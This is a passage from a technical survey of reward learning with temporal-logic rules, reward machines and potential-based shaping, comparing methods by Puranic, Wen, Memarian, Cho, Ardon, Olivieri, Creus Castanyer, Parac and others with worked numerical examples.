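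The algorithm also uses the hard rules during training. It ends an episode as soon as the robot breaks one, and at every step it adds the robustness of the trajectory so far to the reward. Puranic and colleagues compare this addition to potential-based shaping, which adds reward in a way that provably leaves the best policies unchanged. But the proof requires the extra reward to be a difference between the values of successive states, and the algorithm adds the robustness itself. With their discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays two cells from every obstacle and never finishes would collect 1 at each step, for a return of 100. The robots in the experiments did reach their goals, possibly because most routes on a small grid pass beside an obstacle, which lowers the robustness to 0 for the rest of the episode.

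Puranic and colleagues compare their method with a relative of maximum-entropy IRL. On a 5 × 5 grid, the baseline needed 60 or 70 optimal demonstrations (the paper's text and table differ) to recover an approximate reward, while their method used three, one of them bad. On the 8 × 8 version of FrozenLake, a gridworld with holes in the ice, the baseline needed 800 demonstrations and their method used 5. As in Zhou and Li's comparison with GAIL, the gap is partly due to human input that the baseline lacked, in this case the rule that obstacles are bad. The learned reward map also applies only to grids of the same size, while Zhou and Li's event-based rewards carried over to larger ones.

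### Learning which rules matter most

Drawing the graph by hand becomes tedious when there are many rules. *Learning Performance Graphs From Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) infers it from the demonstrations. For each demonstration, the algorithm draws an arrow from each rule to every rule with lower robustness and labels it with the difference. It then averages these labels over all demonstrations, cancels opposite arrows against each other, and drops arrows whose labels are below a small threshold.

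Suppose one driver scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for speed, and another scores 0.6 for safety and 0.8 for speed. The arrow from safety to speed averages 0.2, and the opposite arrow averages 0.1. Subtracting the smaller from the larger leaves an arrow of 0.1 from safety to speed, so safety gets the higher weight.

The algorithm treats the rule that people satisfy best as the one they care about most. The paper explicitly assumes that the demonstrations accurately reflect what the demonstrators intended. This assumption fails when an important rule is hard to follow. For example, if beginner drivers easily keep to the speed limit but often scrape parked cars, the algorithm will rank keeping to the speed limit above avoiding parked cars.

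In a simulation of an industrial robot that drives to a goal among three obstacles, the learned graph nevertheless led to a good reward, though only 15 of the 30 demonstrations were successful. Over 100 trials, robots trained on the learned reward reached the goal 79% of the time with one learning algorithm and 90% with another, compared with 81% and 93% for a reward that experts designed. With 100 trials, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. But the demonstrations came from an agent that had trained on the experts' reward, so the test doesn't show that the method would work where no such reward exists.

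The paper also reports a study in which 146 people watched driving videos and ranked three rules by how well the driver followed them. The learned rankings differed from theirs in 47.5% of positions, compared with 66% for random rankings. This is clearly better than chance, but on average 1.4 of the three rules were still in the wrong position.

All these rewards stay fixed once the algorithm has computed them, so an agent that finds a better route than the demonstrators gets no credit for it. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023), Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis therefore update the reward and the policy in turn. They want trajectories that satisfy the rules strongly and evenly, so they maximise the sum of the robustness values minus λ times the sum of the differences between them, where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. The values in this table come from their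 own examples:

| Robustness for three rules | Sum | Sum of differences | Objective, λ = 0.2 | Objective, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 1 | 4 | 6 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| −1, 2, −1 | 0 | 6 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The paper uses the last two rows to argue against minimising the differences alone, since the agent would then prefer breaking all three rules to satisfying one. The combined objective has the same defect whenever λ is above 0.5.

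### A formula inside the inverse problem

A formula can also be part of the IRL problem itself, instead of being used to grade finished demonstrations. In *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* (Wen, Papusha and Topcu, 2017), a person writes one formula that describes the task, for example "don't grab object 2 until you have grabbed object 1, and eventually grab both". Everything else, such as which route the expert prefers, comes from the demonstrations.

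The formula must be co-safe, meaning that a finite number of steps is enough to prove that a trajectory satisfies it. For example, "reach the goal without hitting an obstacle" is co-safe, but "never hit an obstacle" isn't, because a robot that keeps running could always hit one later.

The algorithm converts the formula into a finite automaton and combines it with the environment. In the paper's example, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid must visit two green cells before entering a yellow one, while avoiding red cells. Four automaton states record which green cells the agent has visited, and two more record success and failure. The combined model has at most 600 states, each a pair of a cell and an automaton state. IRL on these pairs can assign the same cell different rewards before and after the agent has visited the green cells. The automaton provides the same kind of memory as a reward machine,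 but the algorithm builds it from the formula, so nobody has to design it by hand.

Memory alone doesn't make the agent finish the task, because the reward still only has to explain the demonstrations. Wen and colleagues therefore add another term to the objective. The algorithm looks for the reward that maximises

log-likelihood of the demonstrations + µ · g(probability of satisfying the formula),

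where g is an increasing function and the person chooses the weight µ. Suppose one reward gives a log-likelihood of −10 and a probability of 0.60, another gives −12 and 0.95, and g leaves the probability unchanged. With µ = 1, the objective is −9.4 for one and −11.05 for the other, so the algorithm picks the reward that fits the demonstrations better. Once µ exceeds about 5.7, it picks the one that satisfies the formula more often.

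To compute the probability, the algorithm assigns 1 to success and 0 to every other state, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an agent next to the goal might reach it with probability 0.8, stay where it is with probability 0.15 and slip onto a red cell with probability 0.05. The value of the agent's current state goes from 0 to 0.8, 0.92 and 0.938, and approaches 0.941.

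This calculation covers every state, including those that no demonstration visits, so an engineer can find out before deployment how likely the agent is to fail from an unfamiliar starting point. Zhou and Li's method does not provide this. However, the engineer must know the probability of every transition in the environment, while Zhou and Li's algorithm only needs to be able to run the environment. In the grid example, the automaton and the extra term each increased the probability of completing the task. Later work extended the approach to agents that observe only part of the state.

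### Inferring the task's structure by queries

If nobody can write the formula, the algorithm may be able to infer the automaton by asking questions. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) builds on L\*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning automata. A person supplies a list of possible subgoals, such as four types of region a drone can visit, but no rule about their order.

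The procedure repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm proposes a sequence of subgoals. A demonstrator carries it out, and the environment reports whether the task is complete.
2. If it is, the demonstrator records several demonstrations of that sequence.
3. After enough answers, the algorithm constructs an automaton that agrees with all of them.
4. It learns a reward by maximum-entropy IRL. The reward network receives the agent's surroundings, its action and the current state of the automaton.
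5. If the resulting policy succeeds too rarely, the algorithm looks for a sequence on which the automaton and the environment disagree, and uses it to start another round.

In the hardest test, the drone must visit regions 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, and any other order makes the task impossible to complete. One intermediate automaton accepted the correct sequence but also 0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, because it allowed the drone to recover from a mistake. A counterexample of this kind corrects the error. The algorithm found the right automaton for all three test tasks within three rounds.

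The drone completed this task 96% of the time on ten new maps. With a reward that depended only on the current state, it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Another baseline, which had four memory bits, one for each type of region, succeeded 11% of the time, although it reached 93% on the easiest task.

Memarian and colleagues attribute this drop to the repeated region. The four bits record only whether the drone has ever visited each region, so they are all 1 both just before and just after the final visit to region 0. But the bits differ at each earlier stage of the correct route (0000, 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111), so the repeated region may not fully explain such a large drop.

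The demonstrator doesn't need to know the rule, which is a clear advantage over writing formulas. But the method needs an environment that reports success and a person willing to carry out sequences that turn out to fail. This is easy to arrange in a simulator but may not be with a real robot and a fragile object.

### Searching for the rule itself

The learned automaton tracks progress through a task. A related problem is to find a readable rule that the expert follows while pursuing some other aim. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) treats each demonstration as the solution to a constrained optimisation problem, in which the person tries to keep some cost low while obeying an unknown formula, so a detour implies that something forbids the shorter path. The algorithm uses the conditions for an optimum to find the formula's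 thresholds and counterexamples to find its structure.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) sets up a game between two algorithms. One searches for a temporal formula that the expert always satisfies but a learning agent often breaks. The other trains the agent to collect as much reward as possible while obeying the latest formula. The reward is known in advance. In a navigation task, it depends only on the distance to the goal, and the unknown rule is "always avoid red regions, and avoid blue ones until you have reached green".

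The agent is necessary because demonstrations alone contain no examples of what the rule forbids. An agent that cares only about reward will drive straight through a blue region, and this gives the search something to reject. A formula's score is the share of the agent's trajectories that break it, but the score drops to zero if even one demonstration breaks it. With made-up numbers:

| Candidate formula | Agent's trajectories that break it (of 100) | Demonstrations that break it (of 20) | Score |
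|---|---|---|---|
| Always avoid red | 40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Always avoid red and blue | 95 | 12 | 0 |
| Always avoid red, and avoid blue until green | 90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The search uses a genetic algorithm that represents formulas as trees, exchanges branches between two promising trees, and adds, replaces or removes parts at random. A numerical optimiser then sets the thresholds, such as the minimum allowed distance from a red region. A penalty for large trees favours simple formulas. The ten state variables in the navigation task give 860 possible starting formulas with a single temporal operator, and the algorithm uses a sample of them.

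### Spreading one violation over many steps

Training an agent to obey such a formula raises a familiar difficulty. Whether a trajectory breaks the rule may become clear only at the end, but the agent needs feedback at each step. Cho and colleagues first compute a cost for the whole trajectory:

cost = α · (1 if the formula is broken, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) · (size of the violation, capped at Υ) / Υ

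The size of the violation is the robustness with its sign reversed. With α = 0.5 and Υ = 1, a trajectory with a robustness of −0.2 receives a penalty of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The algorithm assigns this cost to every step of the trajectory, then gives each combination of state, automaton state and action the average cost of the stored trajectories that contain it. Suppose four stored trajectories begin with the same move. Three obey the rule and have a cost of 0, while the fourth enters a blue region too early and has a cost of 0.6. The shared first move gets (0.6 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.15. The step into the blue region occurs only in the fourth trajectory, so it gets the full 0.6.

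Like other statistical methods of credit assignment, this one needs many trajectories to tell harmful steps from harmless ones, whereas the hand-written rules for ObstructedMaze need only one trajectory.

The agent then maximises its reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm raises λ while violations are too frequent and lowers it when they are rare. The formula therefore acts as a penalty with an adjustable weight, and the agent can still violate it.

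### What the search found

In the navigation task, the search returned an almost correct formula. The true rule is "always avoid red, and (avoid blue until green)". The learned one is "(always avoid red, and avoid blue) until green", with thresholds that differ from the true ones by less than 7%. The misplaced bracket matters only if the agent starts in a green region, because "until green" is then satisfied immediately and the learned formula no longer forbids red. Of the test trajectories that satisfied the learned formula, 1.3% broke the true rule.

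For a rule that required visiting red, green and blue regions in that order, the figure was 18.5%. The learned formula has a similar gap, because an agent that starts in a red region satisfies it without visiting the green or blue ones. This gap may account for some of the violations.

In the hardest task, a gripper has to insert a peg into a tilted hole while keeping the peg in contact with the hole. In new environments, 63.3% of trajectories broke the true rule, though mostly by very small amounts. Among trajectories that satisfied one of the learned formulas, only 11.2% broke the true rule. This suggests that most violations happened because agents didn't obey the learned formula, rather than because the formula was wrong. Cho and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the adjustable penalty lets agents trade small violations for more reward. The other methods they tested did worse,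 with violation rates above 85.9% in new environments in all but one case.

### When a rule and a demonstration disagree

The designs differ in what they ask of a person and in how they respond to a demonstration that breaks a rule:

| Design | The person supplies | The rule's role in learning | Effect of a demonstration that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puranic and colleagues | STL rules, their order, demonstrations of mixed quality | Grades demonstrations, adds to the reward, ends unsafe training episodes | The violating states usually get a penalty |
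| Wen and colleagues | One formula, a model of the environment, demonstrations | Adds memory and a term in the objective | Depends on µ |
| Memarian and colleagues | Subgoals, attempts at proposed sequences, demonstrations | The inferred automaton adds memory | The attempt counts as a "no" and the algorithm doesn't imitate it |
| Cho and colleagues | The task reward, demonstrations without violations | Adds a penalty with an adjustable weight | The search rejects the rule |
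| Zhou and Li | A machine, inequalities, demonstrations | None; only the inequalities act | The values may shift within the inequalities |

None of these designs guarantees that the trained agent will obey the rule. Ending an episode after a violation comes closest, but it applies only during training. Puranic and colleagues test the final policy but do not prove that it obeys the rule.

The safest design depends on whether the rules or the demonstrations are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a person records 100 demonstrations, with an independent 1% chance of making a mistake in each. The chance that at least one demonstration breaks the true rule is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. When that happens, ILCL has to use a weaker formula that permits the mistake. Grading the demonstrations would handle the same data easily, because it would penalize the mistake.

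The comparison reverses when the rule is false. If a person wrongly writes "never enter a blue region" as a hard rule, and every expert crosses one on the way to the goal, the grading method classifies all the demonstrations as bad and penalises the cells the agent needs to cross. More demonstrations don't help, because the method classifies those as bad too. ILCL would discard this formula after the first demonstration. Wen and colleagues' objective lies between these extremes, but they assume that the demonstrations are consistent with the formula, and someone who suspects a conflict has to choose µ without knowing whether the formula or the demonstrations are wrong.

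## First-order conditions and reward machines written by language models

In both of Zhou and Li's papers, an engineer has to write the machine, its counters, the inequalities and the event-recognition code for every task, and reducing this work is left as a problem for future research. Later researchers have reduced it by letting one condition cover many objects, allowing arithmetic inside formulas, or having a language model write the machine.

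### One condition for many objects

The temporal rules for the three gridworlds quantify over time steps. A condition can also quantify over objects:

| Quantifies over | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps | Unlock_Door@t → ∃s < t. Pick_Up_Key@s | If the agent unlocks the door at step t, it picked up a key at some earlier step s |
| Objects | ∀X. Blue_Key(X) | The agent has collected every blue key X |

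In *FORM*, Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2025) introduce first-order reward machines, whose transitions carry conditions over objects. Their test environment is a grid with numbered, coloured checkpoints and a goal cell, and one task is to visit all the yellow checkpoints in any order, then any blue one, then the goal. An ordinary reward machine has to refer to each checkpoint individually. With two yellow and two blue checkpoints, it needs six states and seven transitions, while the first-order machine needs four states and three transitions. The gap widens quickly because an ordinary machine needs a separate state for every set of yellow checkpoints the agent may have visited, which means 64 states for six yellow checkpoints.

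The first-order machine keeps this information in a buffer, a list of everything the agent has observed since the machine entered its current state. "All yellow" becomes true when the buffer contains every yellow checkpoint. "Some blue" is true only at the step when the agent is on a blue one. The machine empties the buffer at each transition, so visits made before the transition don't count afterward. If the task is to visit a blue checkpoint and then all the yellow ones, an agent that crosses a yellow checkpoint on its way to the blue one has to visit that yellow checkpoint again.

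The buffer moves the memory elsewhere without reducing it. The agent must know which yellow checkpoints it still has to visit, so Ardon and colleagues add a yes/no indicator for each yellow checkpoint to the agent's input. Six indicators have 64 combinations, as many as the ordinary machine has states. Only the description that someone has to write, read or learn gets shorter.

In this language, each quantifier applies to a single predicate, so two predicates can't share a variable. That rules out the most natural version of the box-and-key rule from ObstructedMaze, "there is a box b, the agent opened b, and b held this key". A designer could avoid the limit by using a combined predicate such as "opened the box with the blue key", but the labelling function would then have to detect that event.

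### Learning the machine from successes and failures

This system learns its reward machine from the agent's episodes, without anyone writing it. Ardon and colleagues explain in the extended version of their paper that the search starts from a machine without transitions, and the agent acts at random. Once an episode happens to succeed, a program called ILASP looks for the smallest machine that accepts all the successful episodes so far and none of the others. The agent then trains with this machine.

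Early machines tend to be too simple. For example, a machine that requires one yellow checkpoint and then the goal is consistent with the first success. When the agent later visits one yellow checkpoint and reaches the goal without getting a success signal, that episode contradicts the machine and ILASP searches again. If the right machine is among the candidates, a finite number of such counterexamples is enough to find it. But the search can't begin until a random agent has completed the whole task once, which could take a very long time in a maze like ObstructedMaze.

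The table gives the time that ILASP needed for the last search in each task, the one that found the correct machine:

| Task | Ordinary machine | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, never stepping on lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | No answer within an hour | 12.8 s |

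The lava task has three green checkpoints, so "any except number 12" replaces only two alternatives, and both machines have the same number of states. The large reductions come from "all". For the last task, the paper's formula gives 2,184 candidate conditions for the ordinary machine if two transitions may link any pair of states. The first-order machine has about 1,000, even with more predicates to choose from, because it needs fewer states and only one transition per pair.

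The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, plus potential-based shaping that depends on how far the machine is from its final state. Each machine state has its own agent with its own policy, and the agents that contributed to a success share the reward equally.

This division helps with transfer. Ardon and colleagues trained agents to visit two yellow checkpoints and then go to the goal, and reused the result in grids with four and six checkpoints. The machine stayed the same, since "all yellow" covers the new checkpoints. Retraining only the policy for visiting the checkpoints, and keeping the one for reaching the goal, was much faster than starting from scratch. A single policy for the whole machine failed in the new grids. However, someone has to know in advance which policies need retraining. When Ardon and colleagues retrained all of them, the speed-up with six checkpoints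 was marginal.

### Conditions that do arithmetic

In an ordinary temporal formula, a predicate is just a name, and separate code decides when it is true. Olivieri and colleagues specify rewards in *linear temporal logic modulo theories over finite traces*, where a predicate can itself be a first-order formula about numbers or other data. A theory in this sense is a set of symbols with fixed meanings, such as the arithmetic of real numbers. For a warehouse robot, one predicate might be

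(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ id = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

It is true when the robot is within a distance r of the point (x₀, y₀) and the object there has the right ID and weighs less than 10.

The full logic also has a lookahead operator, ○, which gives a variable's value at the next step. For example, the condition ○speed − speed < 2 limits how much a car may speed up in one step. This operator can make the logic undecidable, so Olivieri and colleagues leave it out but keep "next" and "until" for ordering whole conditions. They argue that rewards can be defined without comparing values across steps. This claim seems too strong for a rule about smooth driving, but a designer can usually replace the operator by adding the previous speed to the state.

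Without lookahead, every condition concerns a single step, so a formula becomes a reward in four stages:

1. The software replaces each first-order condition with a letter.
2. A standard tool converts the temporal formula over these letters into a finite automaton.
3. At every step of training, a solver for the chosen theory works out which letters are true, and the automaton moves accordingly.
4. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the automaton reaches an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

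The solver serves as a labelling function for every task in the same theory. To define a new task, a person only has to write another formula. But the environment has to supply x, y and weight as numbers, and a robot with only a camera doesn't have them.

In the simplest test task, a car must pass a checkpoint A and then reach a goal G in a parking lot:

F(distance to A < 0.03 ∧ X F(distance to G < 0.03))

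Here F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". The reward depends on the formula stating what the agent has to achieve. An agent that never moves satisfies the rule "unlock the door only after picking up the key", so an automaton built from that rule would start in an accepting state and reward the agent for doing nothing. The necessary conditions that Zhou and Li write can guide an engineer, but they can't serve as a task formula without an "eventually".

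None of the test formulas for the car or a robotic arm contains a quantifier. In another parking task, the car has to pass two checkpoints in either order, and the formula lists both orders. A formula written this way for six checkpoints would need 720 alternatives, while a first-order reward machine needs one "all". First-order reward machines therefore extend temporal rules to sets of objects, while the other system extends them to measurements.

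### Learning from a missed goal

When the only reward is a 1 at the very end, the agent has nothing to learn from in a failed episode. Olivieri and colleagues address this with *hindsight experience replay*, a 2017 method that stores a failed episode a second time as if the agent had been trying to reach the place where it ended up. Hindsight replay changes the goal, whereas Zhou and Li's rewriting in ObstructedMaze changes the rewards of stored steps.

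Suppose the car should reach (0.2, 0.08) but stops at (0.1, 0.05). Under the real goal, every step of the episode earns 0. In the second copy of the episode, the goal is (0.1, 0.05) and the last step earns 1. The policy network receives the goal as an input, so what the agent learns about reaching one point can help it reach another.

The automaton complicates hindsight replay. Reaching G counts only after the car has passed A, so the full goal is for the car to be at G and the automaton to be in the state "A passed". If the car never passes A in an episode, hindsight replay produces only goals in which the car is at some point and has not passed A. The agent will never face these goals as real tasks.

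A technique from work on ordinary reward machines can supply the other type. Because the agent simulates the automaton, it can copy an episode as if the automaton had been in another state throughout. In one copy the car has already passed A, and hindsight replay then produces the goal "at (0.1, 0.05), A passed". For an automaton with three states, combining this technique with hindsight replay turns each recorded episode into six artificial ones.

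Olivieri and colleagues compared plain training, each technique alone and the combination, with 20 runs each. In the hardest parking task, the car has to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park at the correct angle. It parks successfully if

|x − 0.18| + 0.2·|y − 0.14| + 0.02·|sin θ| + 0.02·|cos θ − 1| < 0.0144,

where θ is its direction. In exactly the right spot, the car may be off by about 33 degrees, but any error in position reduces this allowance.

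Only the combination learned this task. (The paper's discussion contradicts this by listing the task among those where hindsight replay works well alone, which may be a mistake for the version with one checkpoint.) Plain training failed on the harder tasks. The differences were smaller on the robotic arm, and no technique was best throughout, although the combination learned faster in two of the three tasks.

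### A language model as the engineer

People who write formulas or reward machines themselves have to learn the notation. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a description in ordinary English and a picture of the environment. A language model called the generator writes a reward machine, including all its reward values. A second model, the critic, checks the machine against a list of requirements, for instance that setbacks carry penalties and that no combination of rewards encourages reward hacking. The generator revises the machine over several rounds, and a person can replace the critic in any round. The generator also writes a short Python function for each event and a sentence describing what the agent should do in each machine state. The generator was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for all but one large set of tasks.

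For DoorKey, three rounds produced this machine:

| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | The agent is carrying the key | 0.2 | u1 |
| u1 | The agent is no longer carrying the key | −0.2 | u0 |
| u1 | The door is open | 0.3 | u2 |
| u2 | The agent is at the goal | 1.0 | u3 |

The agent also receives the default reward. The function for the key checks what the agent is holding, and the function for the door searches the whole grid for an open door. Both read the simulator's internal data, including cells the agent can't see, so this code wouldn't work on a real robot.

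The task description in the prompt already includes the temporal rule that the agent must pick up the key to unlock the door and then go to the goal. A person therefore still supplies the rule, and the model translates it. The model contributed more in Craftium, a game similar to Minecraft. The task was to mine a diamond, and the requirement to collect wood, stone and iron first came from the model.

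Agents using these machines solved DoorKey in several sizes and three harder gridworld tasks, including KeyCorridor. Agents with the default reward made no progress on the harder tasks, even with a bonus for exploring. As in Zhou and Li's comparison with GAIL, the baselines had no access to the event code, so the gap in performance reflects the events as well as the machine. Each result is an average of only three runs.

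The sentences that describe the machine states allow another kind of transfer. The policy receives the current sentence, such as one about picking up a blue key, encoded as numbers so that similar sentences have similar codes. An agent trained on two tasks solved a third, which combined familiar steps in a new way, without further training. This is consistent with the failure of the single policy in the checkpoint grids, which received only a symbol for the machine state and had to cope with more objects, not a new order of known steps.

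### How often the machines are correct

Creus Castanyer and colleagues list where a person stepped in:

| Environment | Correction by a person |
|---|---|
| DoorKey, BlockedUnlockPickup, Craftium, XLand-MiniGrid | None |
| UnlockPickup | Added the case where the agent drops the key |
| KeyCorridor | Asked for intermediate rewards and suggested entering new rooms |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | Rescaled the rewards, because the arm grasped the object and never moved it |

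The DoorKey machine received no correction, but a person still checked it before calling it correct. The corrections also concern things that Zhou and Li's engineer had to consider: dropping the key, guiding the search through the doors, and choosing the right reward sizes.

The corrected KeyCorridor machine avoids much of the search. Its code checks for a purple door and a red door. The agent earns 0.1 for standing in the purple doorway without the key, 0.2 for getting the key, 0.25 for returning to the purple doorway with it, and 0.5 for opening the red door. This guides the agent well only if the key is behind the purple door. Zhou and Li's machine rewards opening any door and has to limit the rewards to keep the agent from wandering.

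The Craftium machine needed no correction, but its printed version contains an error. It has transitions for wood, stone, iron and diamond in that order, yet it attaches all four rewards to the first machine state, which the agent leaves as soon as it has wood. As printed, it would reward only the wood. Agents learned the whole sequence in the experiments, so the code that ran was probably different.

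For a larger test, Creus Castanyer and colleagues had several open models write reward machines for 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid. Larger models wrote correct machines and code more often. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged the results, and no person corrected them. Qwen3-30B comes from the same family as one of the best-scoring models.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon et al., 2026) uses a stricter test. It accepts a generated machine only if it responds identically to an expert-written one on every possible sequence of events, which an algorithm can decide exactly for finite machines. The language model, Gemma-4-31B, first chose the event predicates from the task descriptions and then wrote the machines. In ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, 114 of the 120 machines matched the expert's. When the model received the expert's predicates, all 120 matched.

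The six failures were malformed machines, which software can detect and send back. None was well formed but wrong, which would be more dangerous because nothing would alert the designer. However, the descriptions were very explicit. One asks the agent to pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box. A 95% success rate on such sentences is weak evidence of how a language model would handle a description that leaves out a prerequisite.

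Parac and colleagues also replace the event code with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model labels which predicates are true from pictures of the environment, so the method doesn't need the simulator's internal data. In a simulated task where a robot places a cube in a drawer, agents succeeded in 87% of episodes, compared with at most 6% for methods without a reward machine. The labels were good enough in most tasks, though in one, labelling errors reduced the success rate from 97% to 53%. But the reward machines used to train these agents were all the experts'. Parac and colleagues test writing reward machines and training agents separately, and never train an agent with a machine that a language model wrote from an English sentence.

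Language models can also have a smaller role. Creus Castanyer and colleagues mention L\*LM, a 2025 system in which the model answers the L\* algorithm's questions, such as whether a given sequence of events completes the task. In the drone experiments by Memarian and colleagues, a demonstrator had to carry out each sequence to find out. L\*LM still needs expert demonstrations.

### Where the reward values come from

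Only Zhou and Li learn the reward values from demonstrations:

| System | Is a person's rule the source of the structure? | Reward values |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Li | Yes, through the engineer who builds the machine | Learned within inequalities |
| Ardon and colleagues | No, the structure comes from successful and failed episodes | Fixed: 1 for success, plus shaping |
| Olivieri and colleagues | Yes, the formula defines the task | Fixed: 1 for satisfying the formula |
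| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Usually, as an English description | Generated, and in Meta-World rescaled by a person |
| Parac and colleagues | Yes, as an English description | Set in the machine, plus shaping |

A fixed reward of 1 leaves few numbers to get wrong, but the agent then needs shaping or artificial experience to guide it. Reward values generated by a language model guide the agent directly, but they can contain the same loopholes as values an engineer picks by hand.

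The generated DoorKey values do well on this point. In Zhou and Li's terms, the goal is worth 1, the door 0.3, closing the door 0, picking up the key 0.2 and dropping it −0.2. These values satisfy four of the five conditions in the DoorKey constraint. They break the fifth, ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0, but its printed sign contradicts its stated purpose, and the values satisfy it when the sign is reversed. With a discount factor of 0.99, picking up and dropping the key forever is worth 0.10, less than the 0.2 for picking it up and keeping it.

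The values for the robot arm are less safe. Creus Castanyer and colleagues prove that a reward machine preserves the best policy of the original task if no loop has a positive total reward and the final reward is large enough. They say all their machines meet the loop condition, but the printed Meta-World machine doesn't. The arm earns 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, then loses 0.4 for letting go, which returns the machine to its first state, so each loop earns 0.2.

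This loop is worth exploiting only if the arm moves fast enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the approach, grasp and release forever is worth 6.9 if each takes one step, while finishing the task is worth at most 2.9. If ten steps separate the events, the loop is worth 0.9 and finishing is worth 2.3. Raising the penalty for letting go from 0.4 to 0.6 would remove the gain from the loop. Neither the critic nor the person who rescaled the rewards caught the problem, but a short program could have found it by adding up the rewards around each loop in the machine.

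## When a temporal rule misleads the agent

Adding up the rewards around each loop catches a mistake the designer has already made, whereas potential-based shaping prevents it by allowing only extra rewards of a form that can't change which policy is best. The rewards in Zhou and Li's machines don't have this form, so a false rule or a badly chosen value can do more damage there.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

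Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the idea in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives every state a number, such as a rough measure of progress. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof that this is harmless is short. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

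[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer sets Φ to 0 in all final states, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, γᵀ·Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero, which leaves the same term. The agent's actions can't affect s₀, so the return of every policy changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

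In 2019, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues used potentials on the states of a reward machine. In DoorKey, for example, the potentials could be −3 without the key, −2 with the key, −1 with the door open and 0 at the end. With γ = 0.99, picking up the key then adds 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and dropping it adds 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97. These are large rewards, but they don't favour any behaviour over another:

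| Behaviour | Return from the default reward | Added by shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still forever | 0 | 3 |
| Pick up and drop the key forever | 0 | 3 |
| Reach the goal after 20 steps | 0.82 | 3 |

The condition that final states have potential 0 is easy to overlook. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines a state's potential as the number of machine states minus the number of transitions needed to reach success. If success is out of reach, it replaces the infinite distance with a large number. As printed, the potential is highest at success and very low at a dead end, so neither value is 0.

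Nonzero potentials in final states can change the best policy. Suppose success is worth 1 and a dead end −1. A short route takes 10 steps and ends in a dead end 5% of the time, while a safe route always succeeds but takes 40 steps. With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.81 and the safe one 0.67. If success has a potential of 4 and the dead end −100, the discounted final potential adds −1.09 to the short route's value and 2.68 to the safe route's, so the agent now prefers the safe route. Setting both final potentials to 0 would restore the original preference.

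Potentials can also be harmless but useless. In the same paper's example machine, the agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. The machine includes a direct transition from the start to success in case the coffee and the office are in the same place. The start and the state "has coffee" are therefore both one transition from success and have the same potential, 3. With the paper's γ of 0.9, fetching the coffee adds 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 to the reward, the same as standing still.

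### Why the learned values have no such guarantee

Zhou and Li contrast their method with shaping, saying they want a reward function that is easy to interpret and gives non-zero rewards only at selected events. This aim is incompatible with shaping's guarantee. Suppose the agent walks into a wall and nothing changes. Shaping adds γΦ(s) − Φ(s) for this step, while the machine gives 0. The two agree only if Φ(s) = 0. Since the agent can waste a step in any state, Φ would have to be 0 everywhere, and shaping would then add nothing. So no choice of non-zero rewards for keys and doors in the DoorKey machine can be potential-based.

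The inequalities and guards still exclude many loops that would let the agent keep gaining reward. They don't exclude a detour that gives reward only once, such as unlocking a door the agent doesn't need, and no check for loops would find it.

If a designer instead tried to learn the potentials from demonstrations, the demonstrations would provide little information about them. The same proof shows that the potentials change the return of every trajectory from a given start by the same amount, so the expert's advantage over the alternatives is the same under any potentials. The designer needs another way to choose them, such as the distance to success in the machine. Shaping also preserves the optimum of the original reward even if that reward is wrong, so the designer has to trust it. This is reasonable in MiniGrid, but many problems that call for inverse reinforcement learning have no such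 reward.

### Advice for a task that never ends

In tasks with no final state, such as patrolling a building, the agent usually maximises its average reward per step, without discounting. Over T steps, the shaping rewards Φ(s′) − Φ(s) add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential Φ is bounded, this sum divided by T shrinks to zero as T grows, so shaping leaves every policy's long-run average reward unchanged.

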